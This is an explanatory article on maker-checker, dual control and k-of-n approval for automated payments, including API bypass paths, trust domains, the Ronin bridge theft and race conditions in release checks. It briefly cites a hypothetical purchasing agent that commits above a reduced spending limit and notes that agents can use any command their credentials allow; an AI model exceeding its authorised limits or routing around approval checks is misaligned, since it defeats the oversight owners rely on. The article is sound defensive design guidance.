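# Dual control and k-of-n approval for automated payments, and API paths that bypass the human checker

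## What maker-checker, dual control and k-of-n approval mean

Maker-checker is a rule in finance and accounting that the person who proposes a payment (the maker) must be different from the person who approves it (the checker). Banks build the rule into their online platforms, and companies apply it in their own accounting systems to supplier invoices, payroll and changes to supplier records. It is a form of segregation of duties, which means dividing a business process among several employees so that nobody can complete it alone. The rule developed when people handled payments, first on paper and later on screens. Programs can now propose, approve and release payments too, which causes most of the difficulties in applying the rule today.

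### One payment from proposal to settlement

Suppose a furniture company owes a timber supplier 40,000 pounds. An accounts clerk enters the supplier's name and bank account number, the amount and the invoice reference in the company's accounting system, then submits the payment. The clerk is the maker. No money has moved yet, and the system records the payment as awaiting approval.

The finance manager is the checker. She compares the record with the invoice and with the supplier's details on file, then approves or rejects it. Her approval changes a field in a database, and the money still does not move until a program acts on that field.

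Release is the step at which the company instructs its bank to pay. The accounting system sends the bank a message with the payment details, using its own credentials. The bank checks that the instruction comes from an authorized party and that the account holds enough money. It then debits the account and passes the payment to a payment scheme, the shared network through which banks pay one another. At settlement, the company's bank pays the supplier's bank, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier. The company can stop the payment on its own until release, but after settlement it generally has to ask for the money back.

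The *Payment Initiation API Profile* from Open Banking, the body behind the British standard for payments started by outside software, sets out the same steps from the bank's side. The software first registers the intended payment with the customer's bank, which marks it as awaiting authorisation. At this point the bank treats the customer's consent as only a claim by the software. The bank then authenticates the customer itself and shows them the payment details, which the customer accepts or rejects as a whole. The software can get the access token (a temporary credential) it needs to submit the payment order only after the customer accepts. If the account requires several people to authorise, the bank tells the software so and may report how many authorisations it needs and how many it has received. The bank also uses separate status codes for an order it has received, one being settled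 and one that has settled, so a successful reply to the software's request does not prove that the supplier has the money.

Open Banking's *P13 • Multi-authorisation for SME* (2018) reported that 665,400 British business current accounts, roughly 14% of the total, had arrangements for more than one authoriser, based on figures from the nine large banks subject to the competition regulator's open-banking order. Some companies, however, collect approvals in their own software rather than at the bank. The same paper describes a treasury manager who builds a payment in the company's business software, has the company's signatories approve it there, and then sends it to the bank, where one person authorises it. The bank therefore sees only one authoriser. In the furniture company's case, the finance manager's approval likewise exists only in the accounting system, so the bank would carry out a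 properly authenticated instruction that lacked it.

### How the three rules differ

Maker-checker assigns roles. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes the version Citi offers its business customers. One person creates the request, and a second, from a pool the company selected in advance, verifies and releases it. Citi recommends at least three people in the pool so that holidays and illness do not hold up payments, but any one of them can release a payment.

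Dual control is any arrangement in which two independent parties must act before something takes effect. Maker-checker is the form of dual control in which one party proposes and the other reviews. Two bank officers who each know half of a vault combination also exercise dual control, but neither proposes anything for the other to check.

A k-of-n threshold, also called a quorum, requires approval from at least k of n eligible approvers. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gave the idea its standard mathematical form for splitting a cryptographic key, and illustrated it with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to take part in every signature is safe but impractical. Requiring any three executives is a compromise. Each approver's contribution is an approval share, which may be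 a recorded decision or, as in Shamir's scheme, a piece of cryptographic material.

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n approvers can release a payment, and any n − k + 1 of them can block it by withholding approval. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, any two approvers can release or block a payment, so payments can still go out when one approver is absent.

A 2-of-3 approval rule does not by itself settle whether the maker can count as one of the two approvers. Suppose the eligible approvers are the finance manager, the treasurer and a director. If a clerk enters the payment, two of the three must approve it, so three people handle it in all. If the finance manager enters it and the system counts her entry as an approval, only one more person has to approve, and the rule gives no more protection than ordinary maker-checker. If the system excludes her as an approver, the treasurer and the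 director must both approve. Three people are again involved, but the rule has become 2-of-2 for this payment, and the absence of either approver stops it.

A policy that reads "two of three must approve" is incomplete because it leaves open whether the maker's own approval counts. Combining it with maker-checker excludes that approval, because only checkers' approvals then count towards k, and a checker is by definition someone other than the maker.

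A second problem is that k counts shares, and one person can hold several. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three pieces of the key, each vice-president two and each other executive one. With a threshold of three, the president can sign alone, which satisfies the k-of-n rule but provides no dual control over the president.

### Why a rule on a screen need not bind a program

The clerk and the finance manager both work through a user interface, which consists of forms, menus and buttons. Most business software also has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the software accepts from other programs. To propose a payment through the API, a program sends a short structured message containing the payee, the amount and the account. It usually also sends an API key, a secret that the receiving system uses to identify which account is giving the instruction.

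That account is often a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The job that sends approved payments to the bank every evening might run under one. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through such tools and APIs. A conventional payment script makes the calls its programmer wrote, in a fixed order, while an agent told to get the timber invoice paid decides which calls to make and can use any command its credentials allow.

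Suppose the accounting system greys out the "Release" button until a checker has approved the payment. The button is part of the program running on the employee's screen, and pressing it only sends a command to a server, the central computer that keeps the payment records and communicates with the bank. If the server carries out every release command from a logged-in account without confirming that the payment was approved, only the button enforces the rule, and a script that sends the same command directly can release an unapproved payment. Nobody has to break in for this to happen, and the programmer who wrote the script may not know that the rule exists.

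The enforcement point is the component that checks the approvals before moving the money and can refuse to move it. A bypass path is any route by which money can move without going through the enforcement point. In the example, the server could have been the enforcement point, but its API is a bypass path because the check is missing.

### The principles behind the control

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. Three of them bear directly on payment approval.

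Requiring a second party applies the principle of separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because the keys can be held separately. Once they are, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham and give the bank safe-deposit box as an example. They already listed programs, along with people and organisations, as possible key-holders.

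Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. For payments, this includes access through the screen, the API, the overnight batch and the repair tool that an engineer uses after a crash. The greyed-out button fails this principle because it controls only one of these routes. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the principle to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed. For example, a checker who approved on Monday may have lost the right to approve by Wednesday.

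Under fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse unless it finds a reason to permit, even in cases nobody has thought about. The furniture company could program its rule in two ways. The first version blocks any supplier payment above 10,000 pounds that has no approval. The second releases a payment only if it finds a valid approval or an explicit exemption. Both treat the 40,000-pound payment the same way. Suppose the company then starts paying refunds through the same system without updating the rule. The first version releases an unapproved 40,000-pound refund because it is not a supplier payment, and nobody notices because everything appears to work. The second version stops the refund, and somebody complains within the hour. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for fail-safe defaults on these grounds, because mistakes in a mechanism that grants permission tend to show quickly, while mistakes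 in one that excludes can stay hidden in normal use. A system fails closed if it refuses whenever a required approval or check is missing, late or unreadable.

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security was about preventing disclosure, the military's concern, whereas a business that controls assets worries chiefly about the integrity of its data. They drew their policy from existing commercial practice, and a central part of it is separation of duty, which means splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each. In purchasing, one employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. An invented invoice then has no matching delivery record, unless some of these people conspire.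 The finance manager's approval of the timber payment is the last of several such separations, and it gives much less protection if the clerk also controls the delivery records the manager checks the payment against.

Separation of duty can be static, applying to jobs, or dynamic, applying to individual payments. A static rule lets a clerk be a maker but never a checker, while a dynamic rule lets a finance manager be either, as long as she is not both for the same payment. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants replying to Clark and Wilson, described a dynamic policy used in business that the US government's criteria for secure computers could not express on their own. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules, so a product's failure to fit a formal model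 is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

### What a second approval protects against

The control works against failures confined to one person or one credential. If the clerk types 400,000 for 40,000, the finance manager has a fair chance of noticing because she has the invoice in front of her. If the clerk invents a supplier, someone else still has to approve the payment. If a thief steals the clerk's password, the thief can propose payments but cannot release them. Kayhan lists the same cases for Citi's customers, along with the scam in which a fraudster deceives an honest employee. Her article is a bank's advice to its clients, and she argues from how the control works, giving no figures for losses prevented.

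*Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, adds that a person who holds several functions can also conceal a fraud after committing it. For that reason, its examples keep the employee who makes card payments from reconciling them, not just from approving them.

Collusion defeats the control by definition, and a higher threshold only makes it harder to arrange. Under Shamir's three-signature rule, a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. Whether groups of three dishonest people are much rarer than groups of two depends on the company, so no formula for k can determine it.

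A shared mistake is harder to anticipate. Suppose an email that appears to come from the timber supplier announces a new bank account. The clerk believes it and updates the supplier's record. When the payment falls due, the finance manager compares the account number with the record, as she is supposed to, finds that they match and approves. Both acted honestly, but the company has sent 40,000 pounds to a thief. A third approver reading the same record would have approved as well. A different source of information would have helped, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had. Approvers need to be different people and to check independent sources of information.

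### Two accounts, one administrator

Independence can also fail when no approver makes a mistake or acts dishonestly. Suppose the furniture company's system correctly enforces maker-checker on the server for every route, and refuses any payment whose maker and checker are the same principal. A principal is an identity that the system recognises as an actor, such as a user, a service account or an agent. The clerk's and finance manager's accounts are separate principals, but one IT administrator can reset both passwords. He resets them, logs in as the clerk to propose a payment, then logs in as the finance manager to approve it. The system records different principals as maker and checker, so the payment satisfies its rule even though one person proposed and approved it.

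The relevant concept is the trust domain, a set of components and accounts that one party controls, so that compromising that party compromises them all. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) define it by shared administration, update authority, key ownership or organisational control. They judge separation by who controls the conditions for an action, not by the number of components. In their view, a second component adds no real separation if one party can alter its rule, manufacture the inputs it accepts (as the administrator does here), disable it or route around it. The paper is a security company's preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but the definition does not rest on any experiment and can be judged on its logic.

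Whether two accounts share a trust domain depends on the threat. The accounts are separate against a thief who has only the clerk's password, but they count as one against the administrator or anyone who takes over the administrator's account. The same reasoning applies to a single agent that holds the credentials for both roles.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a way to find such cases. To learn whether a user called O'Hara can reach a file, they wrote, one must ask whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. On paper, the finance manager, the treasurer and the director can approve the timber payment. But the administrator can also become an approver or make someone else one, and possibly the software supplier's support staff can too. If the company requires a second administrator, whom the first does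 not control, to confirm any password reset or role change on an approver's account, that route no longer connects the clerk's account to the finance manager's.

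## Choosing which actions need approval, how many approvers, and who counts

A company adopting maker-checker has to decide which actions need approval, above what amount, how many approvers must agree (k), how many people are eligible (n), and whether the maker may be one of them. A weak choice on one can undermine a strict choice on another. For example, requiring three approvers doesn't protect payments that fall below the approval threshold.

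### Which actions need approval

Some actions move no money but decide where later payments go. Suppose the furniture company requires approval only for payments above 10,000 pounds. A clerk could then change the timber supplier's bank account number without approval. The finance manager would not notice the change when later comparing a payment with the supplier's record, because the record would already contain the new number. New payees and changed bank details therefore need their own approval, whatever the payment amount.

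Modern Treasury is an American company whose software sends businesses' payments to their banks. Its *Approval Rules Overview* describes separate rules for payments and for the outside bank accounts that receive them. If a rule covers a new account, the system creates the account only after a reviewer approves it, and a user who added an account manually cannot approve it.

A refund is an outgoing payment, but if it can go only to the card or account that originally paid, the main risks are a wrong amount and a refund that nobody was owed. A refund to a different account is as dangerous as a payment to a new payee and should follow the same rule. Currency conversion carries less risk because the money stays with the company. A mistaken conversion of 40,000 pounds into dollars costs the gap between the bank's buying and selling rates, plus any market movement before somebody reverses it. A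 company can reasonably set a higher limit for conversions than for payments.

Changes to the control itself also need approval, since anyone who can raise the limit or add an approver can release a payment indirectly. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a help page from an American provider of business accounts, describes an optional setting that requires two administrators to agree to such changes. The setting covers appointing or removing an administrator, giving someone permission to send money, resetting two-factor authentication and editing the approval rules. Revolut's *Transfer approval processes* describes a narrower restriction that stops everyone, including the account's owner, from editing a rule that applies to their own transfers. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Utilize Secondary Reviews and Approvals to Mitigate Misuse and Errors* describes an option for banks to have a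 department outside operations exercise dual control over their processing limits.

Some payments will match none of the rules. Atlar's *Approval Chains*, the guide to another treasury product, describes a fallback rule that catches these payments and by default requires approval from someone with the owner role. Mercury lets a company route each payment to the head of the department named on it, but a payment with no department skips that step. Any other rules still apply. If the department head is the only approver a rule names, a maker may be able to avoid review by leaving the department field blank.

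*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests letting automated policy clear AI agents' low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel, uncertain or directed outside the organisation. Almost every supplier payment is directed outside and hard to reverse, so this test alone would send nearly all of them to a person. A company that wants fewer reviews also has to decide how much it is willing to lose.

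### Amount limits and split payments

A limit on single payments does not cap the total that can leave without approval. If the furniture company reviews only payments above 10,000 pounds, twelve payments of 9,500 pounds can move 114,000 pounds without review. The maker may have split a larger sum to evade review, or a programmer may have capped the size of each instruction for an unrelated reason. Either way, the payments pass because the rule applies to each one separately.

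Jamie Petrone, an administrator at Yale's medical school, exploited a limit of this kind for years. She could authorise purchases below 10,000 dollars on her own (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut, *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*). From 2013 or earlier, she ordered electronics, or had her staff order them, in batches below that amount and sold them through an out-of-state business. Yale lost about 40.5 million dollars, which would have taken more than 4,000 orders if every order stayed below the limit. She was sentenced to 109 months in prison (IRS, *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics*, 2022).

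A cumulative limit applies the approval threshold to the total paid over a period. With a limit of 10,000 pounds a day, a first payment of 9,500 passes without approval, but a second would bring the day's total to 19,000, so it needs approval. A thief can still send one payment a day and move 114,000 in twelve days. A further limit of 30,000 over any 30 days lets three of these payments through, for a total of 28,500, and stops the fourth. Even then, a thief could take about 365,000 pounds in a year. A cumulative limit restricts how fast money can leave unreviewed, and it works best when somebody also reconciles the accounts often enough to notice the smaller losses.

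The company must also decide which payments to add together. Mercury's daily maximum applies to each team member, so two colleagues, or one thief with two stolen logins, each get a separate allowance. Petrone's use of her staff shows the risk. A total for each payee would catch several makers paying one account, but would miss one maker paying several accounts. Keeping totals for the maker, the payee and the paying account would let each catch payments the others miss, but would also send more legitimate payments for review.

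American law on reporting cash transactions takes a broad approach to the same problem. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the council of federal bank examiners, tells banks to combine a day's cash transactions across all their domestic branches. If the total paid in or the total taken out exceeds 10,000 dollars, and the bank knows the transactions are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of someone who pays 5,000 dollars into a personal account and later that day 6,000 into an employer's account. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) contains both the adding-up rule and a ban on structuring transactions to evade it. A company can do the same by adding up payments across accounts and forbidding deliberate splitting in its policy.

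If a script submits all twelve payments within a second, a system that counts only completed payments may still have a running total of zero when it checks each one, and so let all twelve through. Mercury includes pending payments in its daily total, which prevents this. Modern Treasury's *Creating an Approval Rule for Payment Orders* lists eight conditions that can trigger a review, including amount, currency, creator and payment type, but a running total is not one of them. A company using such rules would have to keep the total in its own software.

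A limit also needs a currency. Atlar's *Configuring Approval Chains* says the system converts each payment into the limit's currency at the exchange rate on the day the payment is created. Modern Treasury lists amount and currency as separate conditions and mentions no conversion, so a company paying in several currencies would probably need a rule for each.

In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the figure to 10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits to a price above the new limit. Modern Treasury and Atlar can produce a similar result by design, because both apply a changed rule only to new payments. A company that tightens a limit because it suspects fraud should therefore also cancel or re-enter the payments already waiting.

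### How k and n trade theft against delay

Raising k makes theft harder but delays more likely. In a simple probability model, a thief can already propose payments and controls each approver's account with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 rule fails if the thief controls at least three accounts. There are ten ways to choose three approvers out of five, so the chance that the thief controls exactly three is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0000768. Including the chances of controlling four or five accounts brings the total to about 0.00008, or one in 13,000.

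The same method gives the chance that enough approvers are at work. If each is available with probability 0.9, both approvers in a 2-of-2 rule are available 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Enough approvers are available 97.2% of the time under a 2-of-3 rule and 99.1% under a 3-of-5 rule. The probabilities of 0.02 and 0.9 are illustrative, and a company should substitute its own estimates.

| Rule | Chance that a thief controls enough approvers | Same chance, with a 1% risk of a thief controlling all of them at once | Chance that enough approvers are available |
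|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0012 | 0.0112 | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00008 | 0.0101 | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0000008 | 0.0100 | 91.9% |

Adding a third eligible approver to a 2-of-2 rule triples the risk of theft but cuts the time without enough approvers from 19% to under 3%. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 lowers both, so on these assumptions its only drawbacks are the cost of finding and training two more approvers and the extra work of a third review. The actual time without enough approvers is probably somewhat higher, because approvers tend to take the same public holidays and a system outage affects them all.

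Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. A user protects funds worth V with several cryptographic keys and chooses the fraction of them, τ, needed to spend the money. The user can assemble enough keys with probability p, and an attacker can with probability q. The user loses all the funds if they cannot assemble enough keys, and has a 50% chance of losing them if both can. The expected loss is therefore V(1 − p) + ½Vpq.

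Both probabilities fall as the threshold τ rises. Ray and Saraswathi assume that p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, where a measures how quickly a higher threshold locks out the user and b how quickly it locks out the attacker. If b exceeds a, the best threshold is then √((b − a)/(ab)). With a = 1 and b = 2.5, it is about 0.77, close to a 3-of-4 rule.

In this model, the best threshold is higher when each key is better protected, for example in a safe. Better protection makes the attacker's chances fall faster as the threshold rises, so requiring one more key adds more security for the same risk of lockout. This suggests that better login security for approvers and better availability are both reasons for a company to consider a higher k.

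Two features of the model limit its use for company payments. First, it treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule because both require two thirds of the keys, which Ray and Saraswathi acknowledge is a simplification. Under the table's assumptions, a thief has a probability of about 0.000002 of defeating 4-of-6, roughly 1/500 of the probability for 2-of-3, and 4-of-6 is also slightly more available, at 98.4%. Second, the model treats lockout as a total loss. This fits a bitcoin owner who has lost the keys, but a company that cannot find an approver usually pays its supplier late. Its lockout cost is therefore much smaller than V, which favours a higher threshold than the formula gives.

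### Approvers under one party's control

The table's third column adds a 1% chance that a thief takes over one administrator who controls every approver's account. For the 3-of-5 rule, the risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00008, or about 0.0101, which is 130 times the original figure. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 then cuts the risk by less than 1%, compared with about a hundredfold without the shared administrator. Requiring a second, independent administrator for password resets would reduce the risk far more than requiring a fourth approver.

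The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 shows the problem. The bridge let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between Ethereum and Ronin, a separate network run by the game's developer, Sky Mavis. Nine computers called validators held the signing keys, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. *Back to Building*, the company's post-mortem, reports that Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. An attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and reached all four.

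The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO for help with a surge in traffic, and Axie DAO had authorised Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker, who was inside Sky Mavis' systems, used it to obtain the last signature, then took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, in two withdrawals. Sky Mavis did not properly monitor large outflows and discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw funds.

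If nine independent parties had each held one key, and a thief had a 2% chance of controlling each party, the chance of the thief collecting five signatures would have been about one in 2.7 million. Because Sky Mavis held four keys, the thief needed only Sky Mavis and any one of the five other parties, a chance of about one in 520. The forgotten permission removed the need for another party, which raised the chance to one in 50, the same as that of breaking into Sky Mavis alone.

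Sky Mavis' *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had lowered k to five to maintain availability, because some validators fell behind the network or got stuck while synchronising. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight of nine, announced more validators, and named the small number of validators as the root cause. The post-mortem's account suggests that who controlled the validators mattered more than how many there were. A larger set gives no protection if one company can still obtain enough signatures. If the nine validators had been under separate control, the attacker would have had to break into five organisations.

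A company can check its rule by finding the largest number of approvals, m, that any one party can obtain. The threshold k must be greater than m to stop that party from releasing a payment alone, and no greater than n − m if payments are to continue without it. When Sky Mavis held four of nine keys, only a threshold of five met both conditions. Once it could also obtain Axie DAO's signature, m was five and no threshold did. The new threshold of eight guarded better against theft but let any two validators stop withdrawals. If each validator were available 90% of the time, enough would be available to approve a withdrawal only about 77% of the time under an eight-of-nine rule, against 99.9% under five-of-nine.

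Software checkers can make the same mistakes even when they have different administrators. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure does not translate directly into a risk for payments, because two checkers that both wrongly approve a payment always agree. The company needs to know how often both err on the same payment. If each misses 10% of fraudulent payments, both miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when they miss the same ones, and then the second checker adds nothing. A company should measure this overlap on sample payments before counting two models as two approvers.

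### Whether the maker counts

Counting the maker as an approver can weaken the rule more than a small change in k or n. If a thief takes over the finance manager's account under the furniture company's 2-of-3 rule, the chance that the thief can release a payment is about 0.04 when her proposal counts as an approval and 0.0004 when it does not. The stricter rule is slower because both other approvers are available only 81% of the time, while at least one is available 99% of the time. A company that wants a true 2-of-3 rule for every payment needs four eligible people, so that three remain after it excludes the maker.

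Products differ on whether a payment's creator counts as an approver. Mercury's *Enforcing separation of duties for per-payment approvals* explains that, by default, a creator who is in the approval chain automatically approves their own payment. If an administrator turns on a setting to prevent this, Mercury excludes the creator and blocks submission when there is no other approver. The setting does not cover employee reimbursements or the daily maximum, so a company that relies on the daily maximum to catch split payments cannot assume that a second person reviews them.

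The money-transfer company Wise says in *How do Payment Approvals work?* that team members cannot approve their own payments and that a business can require approval from one or two other people. Brex, an American provider of company cards and accounts, said in its 2024 instructions that a second administrator had to approve an administrator's payment, unless the company had only one administrator. That exception lets a small company keep making payments, but it also lets the person with the most power over the account make them without a second person's approval.

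Modern Treasury does not let people review a payment they created manually or have already reviewed, according to its *Review payments orders for approval*. This wording does not specify who counts as the maker of a payment that arrives through the API. For some customers, administrators can also review any payment, even if they do not belong to the group named in the rule, so n includes every administrator as well as the listed reviewers.

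Atlar also excludes the creator by default, but one person can sometimes supply two approvals. Atlar calls each rule an approval chain, and a payment can trigger several. A user can approve only one step in each chain but can approve steps in different chains. Suppose the furniture company has one chain for large payments and another for foreign suppliers, each requiring one approval from the finance team. A large payment to a foreign supplier triggers both chains, and the same team member can approve both. Modern Treasury's *Create an approval rule* describes a similar outcome, in which one finance reviewer satisfies two rules that each require one. A company that wants two people to approve a payment can require two approvals in a single rule.

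A rule can require a more senior approver without requiring more approvers. In Atlar's example, payments below 10,000 euros are approved automatically, and larger ones need one approval. Up to 100,000 euros, a treasury analyst, the head of treasury or the chief financial officer can approve. Above 250,000 euros, only the chief financial officer can. The largest payments therefore have the fewest eligible approvers, and a thief who controls the chief financial officer's account can approve any of them. With creator approval off, a company also cannot release a payment of that size if its only chief financial officer created it. Requiring the chief financial officer and one other person would protect large payments better, and naming a deputy for each role would allow them to be approved during absences.

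## Enforcing approval in the system that moves the money

A 2-of-3 rule protects the furniture company only if some component counts the approvals and can block the payment. The company could put that check in the screen its employees use, the gateway that receives API requests, the payment service that instructs the bank, or the database that holds payments and approvals. It could also rely on the bank for the check, or on the blockchain if it pays in cryptocurrency.

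### Five places for the check

The table lists six ways an unapproved payment could leave the company and shows what would happen if approval were checked in only one place. It assumes the gateway can look up approvals. The last column also assumes approvers authorise each payment at the bank, or sign it on the blockchain, with credentials that the company's own systems do not hold.

| Route | Screen | API gateway | Payment service | Database | Bank or blockchain |
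|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script sends the release command from outside | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| An internal job calls the payment service directly | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A repair tool writes an instruction into the queue for the bank | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Stops |
| A database administrator inserts false approvals | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |
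| A program contacts the bank with its own copy of the credential | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| A thief controls k approvers' logins, including those at the bank | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

A check on the screen, like the greyed-out "Release" button, restricts only people who use the screen. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 285 reported vulnerabilities in this category in October 2026. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit software security group, tells developers to enforce authorisation on the server. It also warns that a caller may be able to switch off a server-side check by removing a parameter or causing an error.

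An API gateway is a server that requests from outside programs pass through to reach a company's systems. It stops the script, but jobs inside the company's network and an AI agent's actions may never cross it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, explains that an agent acts through tool calls made during its own run, with no built-in checkpoint between the model's decision and the effect. The team in that account moved its check to the layer where the agent calls its tools. That covers the agent, but not a nightly payment job or a repair tool that never uses that layer. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, both the gateway and the service behind it enforce access restrictions, and the service that executes the payment checks the approval record.

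The payment service is usually the best place for the main check. Payments from screens, jobs and agents that use the company's normal bank connection all pass through it, and it can read the payment, the rule and the approvals at the moment of release. But the check relies on those records being accurate, so if someone who can write to the approvals table inserts two approvals that nobody gave, the service will count them.

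The database can enforce its own rule, such as rejecting any new bank instruction that lacks k valid approvals. The rule also applies to the repair tool, but administrators can usually get around it. In the open-source database PostgreSQL, for example, row security restricts which records each user may see or change. Superusers always bypass it, and table owners bypass it by default. A payment service that logs in as the table's owner is therefore exempt unless the company changes that default.

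Approvals given at the bank can remain effective even if an attacker takes complete control of the company's own systems. However, the bank does not have the timber invoice, cannot check approvals that exist only in the company's software, and can apply its rule only to accounts it holds.

On a blockchain, a smart contract (a program that the network runs) can require signatures from k of n keys and check them in the same step that moves the money. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, point out that valid signatures prove only that the configured keys signed. They do not show that the approvers understood the payment or that the company chose its signers sensibly. Whoever holds the key for upgrading the contract may have more power than any approver, since an upgrade can change the approval rule.

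*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that controls at different layers catch different failures and that none is sufficient alone. The furniture company could sensibly combine a main check in the payment service, a simpler rule in the database behind it, and a second authoriser at the bank for the largest payments. Requiring two people to authorise every payment at the bank would be safer still, but approvers would have to review each payment twice or give up the invoice matching in the company's own software.

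### The release check

The release service is the part of the payment service that can instruct the bank. When a person or program asks it to release a payment, it should take only the payment's identifier from the request. It should then do the following in one database transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all.

1. Load the stored payment and lock its record. Refuse if the payment does not exist, or if someone has already released or cancelled it.
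2. Find the approval rule in force for this payment, which gives k and the list of eligible approvers. Refuse if no rule matches.
3. Load the payment's approvals. Keep those that match its current details, have not expired and have not been used.
4. Discard any approval from the maker or from a principal who is not eligible now.
5. Count the distinct principals that remain. Refuse if there are fewer than k.
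6. Mark the approvals as used and the payment as released, add the instruction to the queue for the bank, and commit the transaction.

If any step produces an error, the service refuses and the database undoes the whole transaction.

Suppose the £40,000 timber payment needs two approvals and the database holds five approval records. One is from the clerk who entered the payment. Two are from the finance manager, who approved it on her laptop and again on her phone. The treasurer approved it before the clerk corrected the supplier's account number, and the director's approval expired last week. The release check blocks the payment because the finance manager is the only valid approver, although a program that just counted records would have released it.

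OWASP describes an attack in which malware adds new payment details to the request that authorises a payment, and a badly built server checks the original payment but carries out the new one. A release service that takes only the identifier from the request prevents this attack because it ignores the added details.

If the system loads the approval rule at release, a tightened limit applies to payments already waiting. The drawback is that a relaxed rule does too. A cautious company can store the rule that applied when the maker submitted the payment and require approvals that satisfy both versions.

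### When someone edits a payment during release

A race condition is a fault that depends on the order in which two programs act. One can occur if the release service runs the check above without locking the payment, then reads the record again to write the bank's instruction.

- At 10:00:00.00, the service reads the payment of 40,000 pounds to the timber supplier. It finds two valid approvals, so the check passes.
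- At 10:00:00.02, a thief using the clerk's login replaces the supplier's account number with another. The system cancels both approvals because the payment has changed.
- At 10:00:00.04, the service reads the payment again, copies the new account number into the instruction and sends it to the bank.

The thief receives 40,000 pounds without forging an approval. Cancelling the approvals does not help because the service has already counted them. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A person would rarely hit a 40-millisecond gap by chance, but a script can submit the edit and the release request together thousands of times.

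The release service needs a lock as well as a single transaction for both reads, because under PostgreSQL's default settings the second read can return changes that another program has committed since the first. *Explicit Locking*, in the PostgreSQL manual, describes a suitable lock. If a program reads a record with SELECT FOR UPDATE, no other transaction can change or delete that record until the program's transaction ends.

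With the lock, only two orders are possible. If the thief's edit commits first, the release service reads the new account number, finds no approvals that match it and refuses to release the payment. If the service locks the record first, the edit has to wait until the instruction in the queue already contains the supplier's correct account number. The code that handles edits should then reject the change because the company has already released the payment. Otherwise, the company's records would show an account it never paid.

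The database applies this lock to every program that tries to change the record, including one whose author knew nothing about the approval rule. PostgreSQL also offers advisory locks, but they are a poor choice here because they work only if every program explicitly acquires them.

The lock covers only the records the service requests. If the payment record contains a supplier number and the service looks up the bank account in the supplier's record, a thief can change the supplier's record instead. The company can prevent this by copying the account number into the payment record when the maker submits the payment, or by locking the supplier's record too. The service should also lock the approvals it counts, so an approver cannot withdraw one while the service is processing the payment.

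Locking individual payments does not protect a cumulative limit. If two payments of 6,000 pounds reach the release service together under a daily limit of 10,000 pounds, two copies of the service can each lock a different payment record, read a daily total of zero and release the payment without approval. To prevent this, the company can keep the daily total in a single record that the service must lock and update. It can also set the database to serializable isolation, the strictest level, under which the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one after another.

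Developers cannot assume that someone has already chosen the strict setting. *Alone Together* (2017), a paper on database programming, cites a survey that found no evidence of applications changing their database's default isolation level. It also cites a finding that weaker settings put 13% of data integrity rules at risk of violation across 67 open-source web applications.

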